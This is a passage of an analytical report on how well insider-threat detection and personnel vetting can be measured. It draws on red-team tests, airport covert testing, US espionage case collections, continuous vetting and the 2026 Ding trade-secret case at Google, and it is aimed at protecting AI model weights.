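Suppose an AI developer stages 20 thefts of a dummy file over a year and its security team notices 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 200 tests and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 94%. Even if the team noticed all 20 thefts, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of one in seven, by the rule of three.

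Twenty tests are still enough to tell good monitoring from mediocre monitoring. A team that catches 90% of such acts is about 90 times as likely to score 18 out of 20 as a team that catches 60%.

The interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the 20 acts are independent examples of the thefts the developer worries about. If one engineer made all 20 copies in the same way from the same desk, the developer has more or less run one test 20 times.

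### Invented thieves in real records

In an early test on a working corporate network, Maloof and Stephens (2007) evaluated *elicit*, a system that looks for employees gathering information unrelated to their jobs. A red team, people who play the adversary, wrote 15 scenarios inspired by public cases such as that of Aldrich Ames and acted out five of them from their own accounts during normal operations. Three of the five were each performed by two people, which made eight runs. An intermediary kept the red team and the researchers apart so that the researchers could not tune the system to the tests.

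The system flagged the planted insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active, or 84%. The 95% interval is 60% to 97%, which is too narrow because the 19 days came from only eight runs, and an insider missed on one day will probably be missed on the next. The system also flagged an average of 23 of 1,548 users a day, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. That adds up to nearly 6,000 flags in a working year. If a company had one insider who was active on one day of that year, it would have to find that insider's flag among all the others.

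A larger test came from ADAMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. Monitoring software at an unnamed business recorded about 1,000 actions a day for each of about 5,500 people. A red team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon, wrote stories about invented insiders based on past cases, then added the insiders' actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fitted the story. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

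In September 2012, 13 planted insiders were active on 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). In October, six planted insiders were active on 44 user-days. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start their own company.

The researchers ran 484 experiments with many detection methods. They scored each method with the same accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph. In these experiments, the index is the chance that a method ranks a planted user-day as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Their best result for user-days was 0.979, well above 0.90, a generous estimate for the polygraph. But the index is a poor guide to what an investigator would find, as two methods tested on the September data show.

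| | General anomaly detector | Detector designed for this type of conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy index | 0.970 | 0.806 |
| Planted days in the top 50 | 2 of 98 | 9 of 98 |
| Planted days in the top 500 | 3 of 98 | 43 of 98 |
| Planted days in the top 5,000 | 72 of 98 | 48 of 98 |

A team that could examine 500 user-days would find 43 planted days with the second method and three with the first. The first method scores higher on the index because the index covers the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of user-days that no investigator will reach. With more than 100,000 user-days in a month, a planted day can look stranger than 98% of them and still rank below 2,000 others.

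The second method did well partly because the red team happened to stage the kind of plot that the method was designed to detect. A detector based on web activity did no better than guessing, since the planted insiders made little use of the web. Senator and colleagues rightly concluded that "the metrics are only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ". They said their system was not yet ready for deployment and called for repeat tests with different insiders. The red team had staged the main scenario only six times over the two months, so the 142 planted user-days amount to far fewer than 142 independent tests. Picking the best of 484 experiments also overstates the winner's performance, although the leading method scored almost equally well in both months.

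The great strength of ADAMS was that its innocent people were real, so most of its false alarms were real mistakes. The researchers assumed that everyone outside the red team was innocent, so any real thief it flagged would have counted as a false alarm. The field's most widely used benchmark is synthetic, with both the ordinary employees and the thieves invented. Researchers who now want to test how well language models read security logs face the same shortage of real records with known answers.

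### The enrichment ratio

A company will also want to know whether a tool finds anything among its real staff, where the number of offenders is unknown. Greitzer and Ferryman propose a measure for this, the enrichment ratio. In their example, a tool analyses 5,000 employees and lists the 50 it ranks as most suspicious. An evaluator draws another 50 at random from the rest, shuffles the two groups together and gives the 100 files to a panel of experts. The panel considers 24 of the tool's 50 to be of real interest, and one of the random 50. The enrichment ratio is

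(24 / 50) ÷ (1 / 50) = 24.

Finding the same number of interesting people by picking files at random would require reading about 24 times as many files. The calculation uses only the shares in two small groups, so nobody has to know how many offenders the company has or review all 5,000 files.

The ratio is less precise than it looks because its denominator depends on one file. If the panel had picked two of the random 50, the ratio would have been 12. A standard 95% interval runs from about 3 to 170, so the tool almost certainly beats random choice, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

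A tool can also have a high ratio and still miss most of the people who matter. If 2% of the 4,950 employees not on the list deserve the same interest, there are 99 of them, and the tool has found 24 out of 123, or about 20%. The experts are also judging suspicion rather than guilt. If they and the tool's designers share a mistaken idea of what a thief looks like, the ratio will be high even though the tool misses actual thieves.

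### Forecasting a system's performance

A company choosing between monitoring systems would like to know how well each would work before buying one. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called SCITE from March 2016 to December 2019 to make such forecasts possible. IARPA's *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) Program* (2015) describes the plan.

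Research teams would receive an anonymised description of part of a real detection system, with figures such as the error rates of its components. They would then forecast the share of the people being sought that the system would flag, and the share of flagged people who were being sought. Each forecast needed a range that the team was 60% sure contained the answer. By the end of the programme, the ranges were supposed to contain between 50% and 70% of the answers and extend, on average, no more than 15 percentage points either side of the forecast. Without the limit on width, a team could meet the first target by giving very wide ranges.

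Someone also had to determine the correct answers against which to judge the system. IARPA illustrates its method with an organisation of 10,400 people whose system flags 400 as seriously dissatisfied. Analysts review 100 of the flagged people and 100 of the others without knowing which are which, and judge 50 of the flagged people and 5 of the others to be dissatisfied. Scaled up to the whole organisation, that makes 200 dissatisfied people whom the system flagged and 500 whom it missed, so it found 29% of them. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the second sample, which included only five dissatisfied people. Because of chance in that sample alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

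The method suits common traits such as dissatisfaction, but if the 10,000 unflagged people included only ten spies, a sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none. IARPA therefore planned to have some users of the real systems "play espionage", and the analysts would know who they were.

In the first phase, three teams competed on problems set by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Matsumoto, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Inference Enterprise Modeling for Insider Threat Detection Systems*). The most useful published result, on overconfidence, comes from *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Approaches for Forecasting Binary Inference Performance* (Vermillion, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), which used two statistical methods to answer 18 forecast questions and checked the forecasts against the true answers. The central forecasts were similar, but the method that gave wider ranges scored better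 on measures sensitive to their width. A security manager who hears that a new system "will catch 80%" should ask for the range around that figure and allow for the range being too narrow.

SCITE's other half developed prompts that a spy would react to differently from an ordinary employee. By the third year, at least half of the people playing spies were supposed to show the telltale reaction, at more than 20 times the rate of ordinary users. If one user in 1,000 were a spy, even a ratio of 20 would mean that only about 2% of those who reacted were spies. IARPA's *SCITE*, a summary page, reports that one organisation trusted by the government and one commercial organisation deployed both kinds of tool, but it gives no accuracy figures.

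Much of this work used volunteers in simulated workplaces. *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack* (2021) describes a design in which each participant played the loyal employee and the insider in turn, which prevents differences in personality from being mistaken for signs of guilt. But these volunteers, like the students who committed mock crimes for polygraph studies, did not risk losing their jobs or going to prison.

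### Ninety-six per cent failure at US airports

Covert tests have a longer history at airport checkpoints. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past screeners, who failed 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, ABC News). The screeners' detection rate was 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 12%. Seventy tests are enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that a control is bad, though too few to show that one is nearly perfect.

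The Washington Times (2015) reported that John Roth, the department's inspector general, told senators the testers were ordinary auditors with no specialist training in beating security. That makes the result worse, since professionals should have done at least as well. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had found similar failures in its own covert tests, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Agreement between two sets of testers is good evidence that the fault lay with the checkpoints and not with one team's methods.

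When the inspector general's office repeated the exercise in 2017, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC News source cited by International Airport Review. The official summary, DHS OIG (2017), confirms that the testers found vulnerabilities but omits the details, which are classified. Screening may have improved between the two rounds, or the second round may have been easier. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number and kind of tests.

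DHS OIG's tests of doors and staff entrances are closer to the insider problem. In January 2012, it reported weaknesses that could have let people without clearance reach aircraft and checked baggage unaccompanied (DHS OIG, 2015). It again found vulnerabilities in access control in 2019 (DHS OIG, *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas*).

### Advance warning at Y-12

A planted test is unreliable if the people being tested know what is coming. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes components for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium, fought off simulated attackers in four staged assaults. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. When they won them all, the site's manager became suspicious. The Energy Department's inspector general investigated and found that two of the guards had watched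 the simulations of all four attacks the day before (DOE OIG, *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties*, 2004). Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the inspector general judged the results tainted and unreliable.

The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s, in which managers told guards beforehand which building the attackers would target, or guards tampered with the equipment that registered simulated hits. The investigators considered this testimony compelling but found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees whom witnesses named denied the allegations.

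The security contractor, Wackenhut, helped plan the exercises and took part in them. The government considered the company's performance when setting its fee. Wackenhut therefore had the opportunity and a reason to cheat. The inspector general recommended stronger barriers between those who plan a test and those who take it.

Nine years later, the same thing happened with a written test. After intruders got into Y-12 in July 2012, inspectors arrived to examine the guard force. The night before guards were due to take a test of their security knowledge, an inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle. According to DOE OIG's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the questions and answers had reached many officers. Federal officials had sent the test to the site's main contractor to check its accuracy, and a manager there forwarded it to the company that employed the guards.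 That company insisted nobody had meant to cheat, but the inspector general found this hard to believe.

During covert tests of access controls in 2006, TSA officials also warned airport staff about the testers' methods and described one of the testers, according to Defense Daily.

The manager noticed the problem in 2003 by comparing the result with the simulations' prediction. An AI developer could do the same with little effort by having its testers write down, before each round, how many staged thefts they expect the security team to catch. If the team catches far more than predicted, it may be excellent, but the result is also a reason to check who knew about the test.

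### What staged insiders leave out

Testers can stage only the attacks they think of. The ELICIT and ADAMS red teams both worked from past cases, which is sensible but biases the tests towards the methods of people who were caught. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, ADAMS researchers Young, Memory and colleagues ran a prototype on eight months of real activity containing scenarios that its developers had neither seen nor thought of. They report that it detected a large variety of them. This shows that a system can catch plots its designers did not foresee, although the red team still had to think of them.

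Evaluators can widen the range of tests by giving testers a goal instead of a script, as the ELICIT researchers did, and by changing the testers regularly. They should also choose scenarios based on which thefts would do the most harm. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) recommended that the TSA take a similar approach.

Planted insiders can also stand out merely because they are planted. Greitzer and Ferryman mixed writing by Ames, Benedict Arnold, Adolf Hitler and three others into the emails of 167 employees, then scored everyone's personality from their word choice. The six added writers had the six highest scores for neuroticism. But Arnold wrote in the eighteenth century, and the sample from Ames had only 817 words, while the employees' samples averaged about 31,000. Percentages from short samples are more likely to be extreme by chance. Greitzer and Ferryman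 acknowledge that the two groups differed in obvious ways and offer the exercise only to illustrate the statistics. A developer staging thefts should check that its testers don't give themselves away in a similar way, such as by using newly created accounts.

Real insiders adapt to the controls, and some helped build them. It is therefore best to measure detection separately for testers who know how the monitoring works and testers who don't. If a security team catches 30% of the informed testers and 90% of the uninformed ones, the average of 60% describes neither group. The lower figure matters more for model weights, because the engineers with access to them tend to understand computer systems well. Even that figure can overstate detection, since a tester with a few weeks to plan is much less capable than a foreign intelligence service with years.

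People who expect a test may also watch more carefully than usual. Evaluators can limit this by telling as few people as possible, choosing dates at random and spreading the tests over the year. Always expecting a test is useful if it keeps the team alert, but the measured detection rate will then hold only while the testing continues.

Frequent tests may also lead a team to dismiss a real theft as a drill. If a developer stages 20 thefts a year and suffers one real theft a decade, 200 of every 201 thefts its team encounters will be drills. Analysts therefore need to treat every alarm as genuine until someone outside the team tells them otherwise. Testers also learn more by measuring the whole response, up to when someone cuts off access, than by counting alarms.

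### Why vetting is harder to test

Preparing a false job applicant takes months, compared with an afternoon for a staged theft. The applicant needs a past that referees, banks and police databases will confirm, so the evaluator must either tell these organisations and people about the test or deceive them, which may be illegal. Twenty such tests could take years. Roth's testimony to Congress, *Securing Our Skies* (2016), called the vetting of aviation workers for links to terrorism "generally effective", and supported this by describing how the TSA checked every application and rechecked workers whenever the terrorist watchlist changed. This is evidence that the checks took place, but it is much weaker evidence of effectiveness than his office had gathered on checkpoints by trying to get weapons through them. Hostile states have also got people hired for remote jobs under false identities,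 which is evidence that some employers' vetting can be beaten.

A cheaper test is to slip invented files, each with a hidden problem such as an undisclosed foreign employer, into the vetting officers' normal workload and count how many the officers catch. The evaluator could also give the same file to two officers and see whether they agree. Both tests measure how carefully officers read the files, but showing whether people with undisclosed employers are more likely to steal takes evidence from real offenders.

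## Known spies among US security-clearance holders

Most evidence about real offenders comes from collections of past cases. In 1985 the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been spying for about 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding a research centre on personnel security, which has collected spy cases ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people on the centre's list.

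### How a case gets onto a list

Herbig's list includes Americans convicted of espionage or a related crime. It also includes people who defected, died or accepted a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them. Researchers took the details mainly from news reports, books and court papers. Of the 209 people on the list, 62 had no clearance when they began spying, and 21 of those relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Ten others sold or passed on what they remembered from when they had access.

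*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a second study from the same centre, has a stricter inclusion rule. It covers 83 people who took Defense Department material, were arrested after November 19, 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. This excludes Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, because he had not stood trial. The two collections share cases, such as that of Ana Montes, a senior defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, so when they agree, the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

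Carnegie Mellon's cases include other kinds of insider crime. In 2005 its CERT group and the US Secret Service published the *Insider Threat Study*, which covers 49 incidents in which insiders set out to sabotage an organisation or harm a particular person. The study warns that employers may not report such attacks because the damage is small, the evidence is thin or they fear bad publicity. The list can therefore omit cases that have been discovered.

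*Personnel Security*, an NPSA leaflet for employers, cites the British government's 2013 Insider Data Collection Study as a source on insider acts by people who joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties later changed.

### Motive, length of spying and discovery

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of Herbig's 209 spies, or 49%. Loyalty to another country or cause came next with 52, then resentment, usually over treatment at work, with 27. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports that revenge was the most common motive in the sabotage cases, usually after a bad experience at work. This difference is to be expected, because Herbig's spies passed on secrets while the saboteurs set out to do damage. A study of sabotage is therefore a poor guide to the typical insider for an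 employer worried about theft.

Herbig sorts the spies by when they began:

| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| One year to just under five | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37% to 18%, which Herbig calls heartening. But part of the fall would have happened even if spy-catching had not improved. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and long-running spies from the 1990s and 2000s may still be undiscovered. Suppose equal numbers of spies begin every year for 25 years, and half are caught after two years and half after twelve. A list that closes at the end of the 25 years will include 23 years' worth of the first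 group and 13 years' worth of the second, so long-running spies will make up 36% of the list although they are half of all spies.

Jaros and colleagues measured the time from first theft to arrest for 79 spies. They write in their summary that most spied for less than two years, but by their own count only 32 did (41%). Another 36 lasted two to ten years, and 11 lasted longer.

The record is weakest on how the authorities found these people. Surveillance and tips account for about 60% of the detection methods in Herbig's data, but Herbig cautions that officials withhold such details and sometimes doctor them. Surveillance also usually begins because someone is already under suspicion. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, and investigators started watching him only after that. (Aldrich Ames had passed twice.) Counting surveillance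 as the method of detection in such a case would hide what first raised suspicion.

### Open doors and missed warnings

Case collections are most useful for finding weaknesses, because a single well-documented theft proves that a route was open. Jaros and colleagues know how 45 of the 83 offenders they studied got material out. Seventeen carried it in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax, and ten memorised information.

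The commission that investigated security after Walker's arrest recommended that bags be subject to search at the entrances and exits of military sites. The Defense Department did not adopt the idea, presumably because searches seemed impractical with more than 25,000 people passing through the Pentagon every day. Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, had carried more than 20,000 pages out in a gym bag. One can see that this route deserved attention without knowing the national rate of espionage.

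The mix of methods these spies used is a poor guide to future thefts, because many of the cases date from when secrets were on paper. Electronic files made up 3% of the recorded forms in which Herbig's earliest group passed on information, and 28% for those who began spying after 1989. Memorising and photocopying would not work for stealing an AI model's weights.

Some cases also reveal a failure in another safeguard. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger with no clearance, took classified transcripts from a Washington stenography firm and offered them to the Soviet Union. The firm disposed of secret papers by having staff tear them into four and leave them in a dumpster in an alley. Government auditors had not discovered this practice. Herbig recounts that the firm had lied to them about its procedures, and that they changed their methods afterwards.

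Colleagues often notice worrying behaviour before a spy is arrested. Someone did in 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, and in 23 of those 32 someone reported it. That 72% reporting rate is probably an overestimate, because court records may include witnesses who reported a colleague but miss those who never told anyone.

An experiment avoids this problem because its organisers know who received a warning sign. The research organisation MITRE sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more blatant than the last. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% of such incidents were reported. Many people would find it harder to report a colleague than a stranger's message. Even so, an employer planning its controls should give the 39% more weight than the 72%.

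### A trait without a comparison group

Of Herbig's 209 spies, 68 (33%) reportedly had trouble with debt. Whether this is a good reason to watch employees who owe money depends on how many loyal employees also have trouble with debt, which a list of spies doesn't show.

Suppose that one clearance holder in 100,000 is a spy, and that 40% of spies have a certain trait, compared with 10% of all clearance holders. The trait is then four times as common among spies as among clearance holders in general. Among a million clearance holders, 100,000 would have the trait, and four of them would be spies. Investigators would have to look into 25,000 people with the trait for each spy they found, and another six spies would not have the trait.

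Without the 10%, the calculation is impossible. The same 40% of spies is compatible with very different conclusions:

| Share of clearance holders with the trait | Chance that someone with the trait is a spy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 0.7 in 100,000 |

In the third row the trait is worthless as a warning sign, and in the last it is slight evidence of innocence.

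Herbig offers a rough comparison for one trait, sex. The list has 191 men and 18 women, or more than ten men for every woman. But men held about four times as many of the government and military jobs with access to secrets, according to a 2012 source that Herbig cites. Based on that figure, a man with access was only about 2.7 times as likely as a woman with access to end up on the list. Even this estimate is uncertain, because many of the spies had no clearance and women probably held fewer of these jobs in earlier decades.

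A 2006 Carnegie Mellon study, which Herbig summarises, compared saboteurs with spies and found that most in both groups had experienced stressful events that contributed to the crime. Because the study compared offenders only with other offenders, it does not show how they differed from the many people who go through a divorce or a demotion and stay honest.

A list of cases also cannot show how common spying is. An average of 7.4 of the spies on Herbig's list began spying in each year of the 1980s, compared with 2.6 in each year from 1990 to 2015. Spying may have declined, or the authorities may so far have discovered a smaller share of the spying that began in the later period. The number of people with access and the crimes that officials prosecuted as espionage also changed.

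Researchers could find out whether a trait is more common among spies without collecting files on a million people. They could match each of 83 offenders with four colleagues who had the same kind of job in the same year, for a comparison group of 332. If 33 people in each group had debts, the rates would be 40% and 10%, giving an estimated ratio of 4 with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 6.1. That would be precise enough to show that debt was more common among known offenders, but it wouldn't show that debt caused them to offend.

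### Warning signs in hindsight

Jaros and colleagues compared each offender's conduct before arrest with the government's guidelines for deciding who may hold a clearance. All 83 had done something that could disqualify them, but many of these acts were part of the crime itself, so the finding does not show that every theft was preventable. For example, 81 had broken the rules that protect classified information, and 80 had broken a written commitment to their employer. The researchers acknowledge that by the time someone has done either, it is probably too late to intervene.

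They prefer ten signs drawn from research on preventing violence. Of the 83 offenders, 65 (78%) displayed at least one of these signs. That percentage should also be compared with the percentage among innocent employees. If each of ten unrelated signs appeared in 10% of innocent employees, 65% of innocent employees would display at least one. Some of the signs, such as scouting places to leave documents for a foreign agent, would be much rarer than 10% among innocent people, but others, such as an interest in surveillance technology, are vague.

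Four of the signs can be coded only in hindsight, because a coder records a divorce, a demotion or another setback only if it "facilitated" the decision to steal. Innocent people made no such decision, so a coder could not record these signs for them, even if they had been demoted. Twenty of the offenders had a setback at work that met this test. A manager would need to know how many loyal employees had similar setbacks.

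Two researchers coded each case separately and a third settled disputes they could not resolve. This reduces careless mistakes, but everyone involved knew that the person was guilty. The researchers also recorded an offender as having no children if no public source mentioned any, which may be why 58 of the 83 appear to have been childless.

A fairer test would mix offenders' files with those of their colleagues, remove everything that revealed the crime, and ask coders to mark any warning signs without knowing which files belonged to offenders.

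### Spies who turned after joining

In 74 of the 83 cases, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the person had chosen a job or career in order to steal. The British study and Martin and Mercer's account of known insiders suggest the same.

The true share of infiltrators is probably higher than nine in 83. Some of the longest-running spies on Herbig's list had agreed to work for Cuba before they got their government jobs. Marta Velazquez became an agent as a student in 1983, and her indictment stayed secret until 2013. Kendall Myers followed Cuban instructions to look for work with access to secrets, and he and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for 30 years. If infiltrators are a fifth as likely as other insiders to be discovered, the nine known ones represent 45, and their true share is 38% instead of 11%.

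Checks at hiring may also partly explain why so few known spies were infiltrators. If vetting turns away many people who apply in order to steal, most of the remaining spies will have turned after being hired. These figures therefore support adding later checks, but not relaxing the first one.

### Continuous vetting

In the past, many US clearance holders had a new background investigation only every five to ten years. With a five-year interval, someone who spied for two years before being caught had a 60% chance of not being reinvestigated during that time.

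Several notorious cases added to the pressure for change. In the RAND study *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) single out the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden and an army officer's murder of 13 people at Fort Hood. Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee, had passed repeated background investigations before he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

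The government now uses continuous vetting, an automated system that regularly checks databases for signs of risk. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants, list seven categories of information:

- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- matters specific to the agency

All federal employees, contractors and members of the armed services are enrolled, and those in riskier positions face more checks. They fill in a new questionnaire every five years and must report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others.

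The case collections give some idea of what such a system might detect. Of the 83 offenders, 21 had shown financial problems of the kind that can disqualify someone from a clearance, and 25 had engaged in criminal conduct. Together the two groups contain between 25 and 46 people, depending on how much they overlap, and not all of them would have left a trace in a database. Travel records might have exposed others. Of the 50 recent spies for whom Herbig could determine payment, 34 received nothing, so looking for payments from a foreign state would often not have helped.

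Self-reporting depends on the honesty of the person reporting. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at a US military command in Hawaii, had to disclose his foreign contacts. He reported his Chinese girlfriend under a masculine version of her name and gave her classified information. Of the 83 offenders, 42 failed to report a foreign contact as required. The reporting requirements do not cover spouses and other accomplices without government jobs.

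### What RAND could establish

Luckey and colleagues concluded from documents and expert interviews that continuous evaluation, an earlier name for much the same approach, could cost less in the long run than periodic investigations. They also found that it would use broadly the same kinds of data but check them more often. A system that checks arrest records every week will usually learn of an arrest sooner than one that checks every five years.

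They could not establish that earlier knowledge prevents espionage. Many programmes were still at an early stage, most results were not public, and the study calls their effectiveness "somewhat obscure". It also found that most attempts to monitor behaviour had little or no baseline data, a gap they share with the collections of spies.

The study also cites a 2015 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, which found that the armed services needed a policy on continuous evaluation. That finding concerns whether the programme was properly set up, not how well it operated or whether it reduced harm.

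### What an alert count measures

The number of alerts is the easiest figure for a vetting agency to publish, but it is as ambiguous as the number of cases an insider-threat programme opens. Even if employees' behaviour didn't change, the number of alerts would rise if the agency lowered the debt threshold for an alert, and fall if a court database stopped sending its records.

The number of clearances withdrawn after an alert is more informative, because someone has reviewed each case and decided that it mattered. But nobody will learn what the people who lost their clearances would have done with their access. The Metropolitan Police had the same problem with the applicants it refused.

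An agency could test the system on known events. For example, it could take 500 employees whose arrests appear in court records, then count how many the system flagged and how long it took. If the system flagged 450, its sensitivity to arrests would be about 90%. The agency could also count how many alerts contained information the employee had not reported. These measures would not show how many spies the system catches, since a spy may never be arrested for another crime.

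Measuring the system's effect on harm requires comparing people in it with similar people outside it. The government could have enrolled randomly chosen offices first and compared them with the rest, but everyone is now enrolled. It could still run a similar experiment whenever it adds a new source of data, by using that source for a random half of the workforce a year before the other half. In a workforce of a million, each half would be expected to include only about five spies, so the experiment would have to count something more common, such as serious security violations, and detect them equally well in both halves.

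## Staff accused or convicted of taking secrets from AI companies

Researchers have seven decades of American espionage cases to study, but only a handful of cases against staff of AI companies have become public. None is a proven theft of model weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, reported no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. None had become public by early December 2026 either, although several AI companies had reported break-ins or suspect employees during the year.

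In the leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted, someone outside the company passed on weights that the developer had shared, so neither was a theft by the developer's own staff. As with any clean record, saying that no theft has been confirmed is a much weaker claim than saying that none has happened.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where it trains AI models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in those data centres. The government counted 1,255 copied documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors presented 105 of them to the jury as trade secrets. The seven categories of secrets in the case did not include model weights.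 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the first upload to a personal account to May 21, 2022, and the last of the main series to May 2, 2023. Google discovered the uploads around December 29, 2023, which was 19 months after the first.

Google had nearly found the files three weeks earlier. On December 2 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this, and an investigator questioned Ding on December 8. Ding said the files were evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies were gone. The thousand or so files uploaded earlier did not come up. Google then learned that Ding had pitched to investors in Beijing on November 24 as the chief executive of a start-up. It cut off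 Ding's access, searched its past network logs and found the earlier uploads.

The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer after the interview, less than two weeks before resigning on December 26, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. If Google had searched the full record on December 8, it might have found the files while they were still only in the online account.

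Google's logging worked, since investigators could use it to reconstruct a year of uploads, but Google did not identify those uploads at the time. The indictment describes a system that monitored "certain data transfers", and Ding's way of copying files helped him avoid immediate detection. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that the logs were complete without stopping the theft.

A colleague also helped hide Ding's absence by scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December. Google compared badge scans with the locations of network logins. This is a sensible way to spot a stolen password, but it depends on employees using only their own badges. Investigators discovered the false scans in camera footage.

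How tightly Google restricted access is disputed. The indictment states that only employees whose jobs related to the subject could reach the trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that, according to Ding's lawyers, more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they also said some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so the prosecution had a reason to overstate Google's controls and the defence had a reason to understate them. By convicting Ding, the jury accepted that the measures were reasonable, but that is a legal minimum, and the measures had not stopped him. Tighter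 limits might have reduced what Ding could take, but they could not have prevented the theft altogether, because his job required access to confidential material about the data centres.

Vetting before hiring probably would have found nothing, since the thefts began three years after Ding joined. Later checks on outside business interests might have been more useful, because by December 2022 Ding was attending investor meetings for one Chinese start-up, and by May 2023 was running another, without telling Google about either.

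### What Ding's motive was

The jury also convicted Ding of economic espionage, which required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven convictions for lack of evidence but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that by late 2023 Ding had at most formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier ruling, Chhabria had cited overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

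A researcher who added Ding to a collection of insider cases in January would have recorded a thief working for China, but one who did so in August would have recorded an entrepreneur. In October, a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried still said Ding had given the material to China, although the defence had argued at trial that Ding never transferred it to anyone. Herbig's list of spies also draws on news reports, so some of its older entries may contain similar errors.

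On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The maximum was ten years for each count. The first start-up had offered Ding about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock, so the restitution equals about 13 months of that salary. Staff at other AI companies have now seen that a thief can be caught and that the sentence can be light, but nobody has measured whether the net effect is to deter or encourage theft.

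### A lawsuit at xAI and a recorder at OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accuses of taking confidential files before a move to OpenAI. The allegations are xAI's own account, and an employer claiming trade secrets has the same reason as the prosecutors in Ding's case to describe its protections as sound. The case is mainly relevant to monitoring departing staff. Lawsuits cannot show what share of them take files they should not, but departures are common enough to study. A developer could measure that share by reviewing the last three months of file transfers by everyone who resigns.

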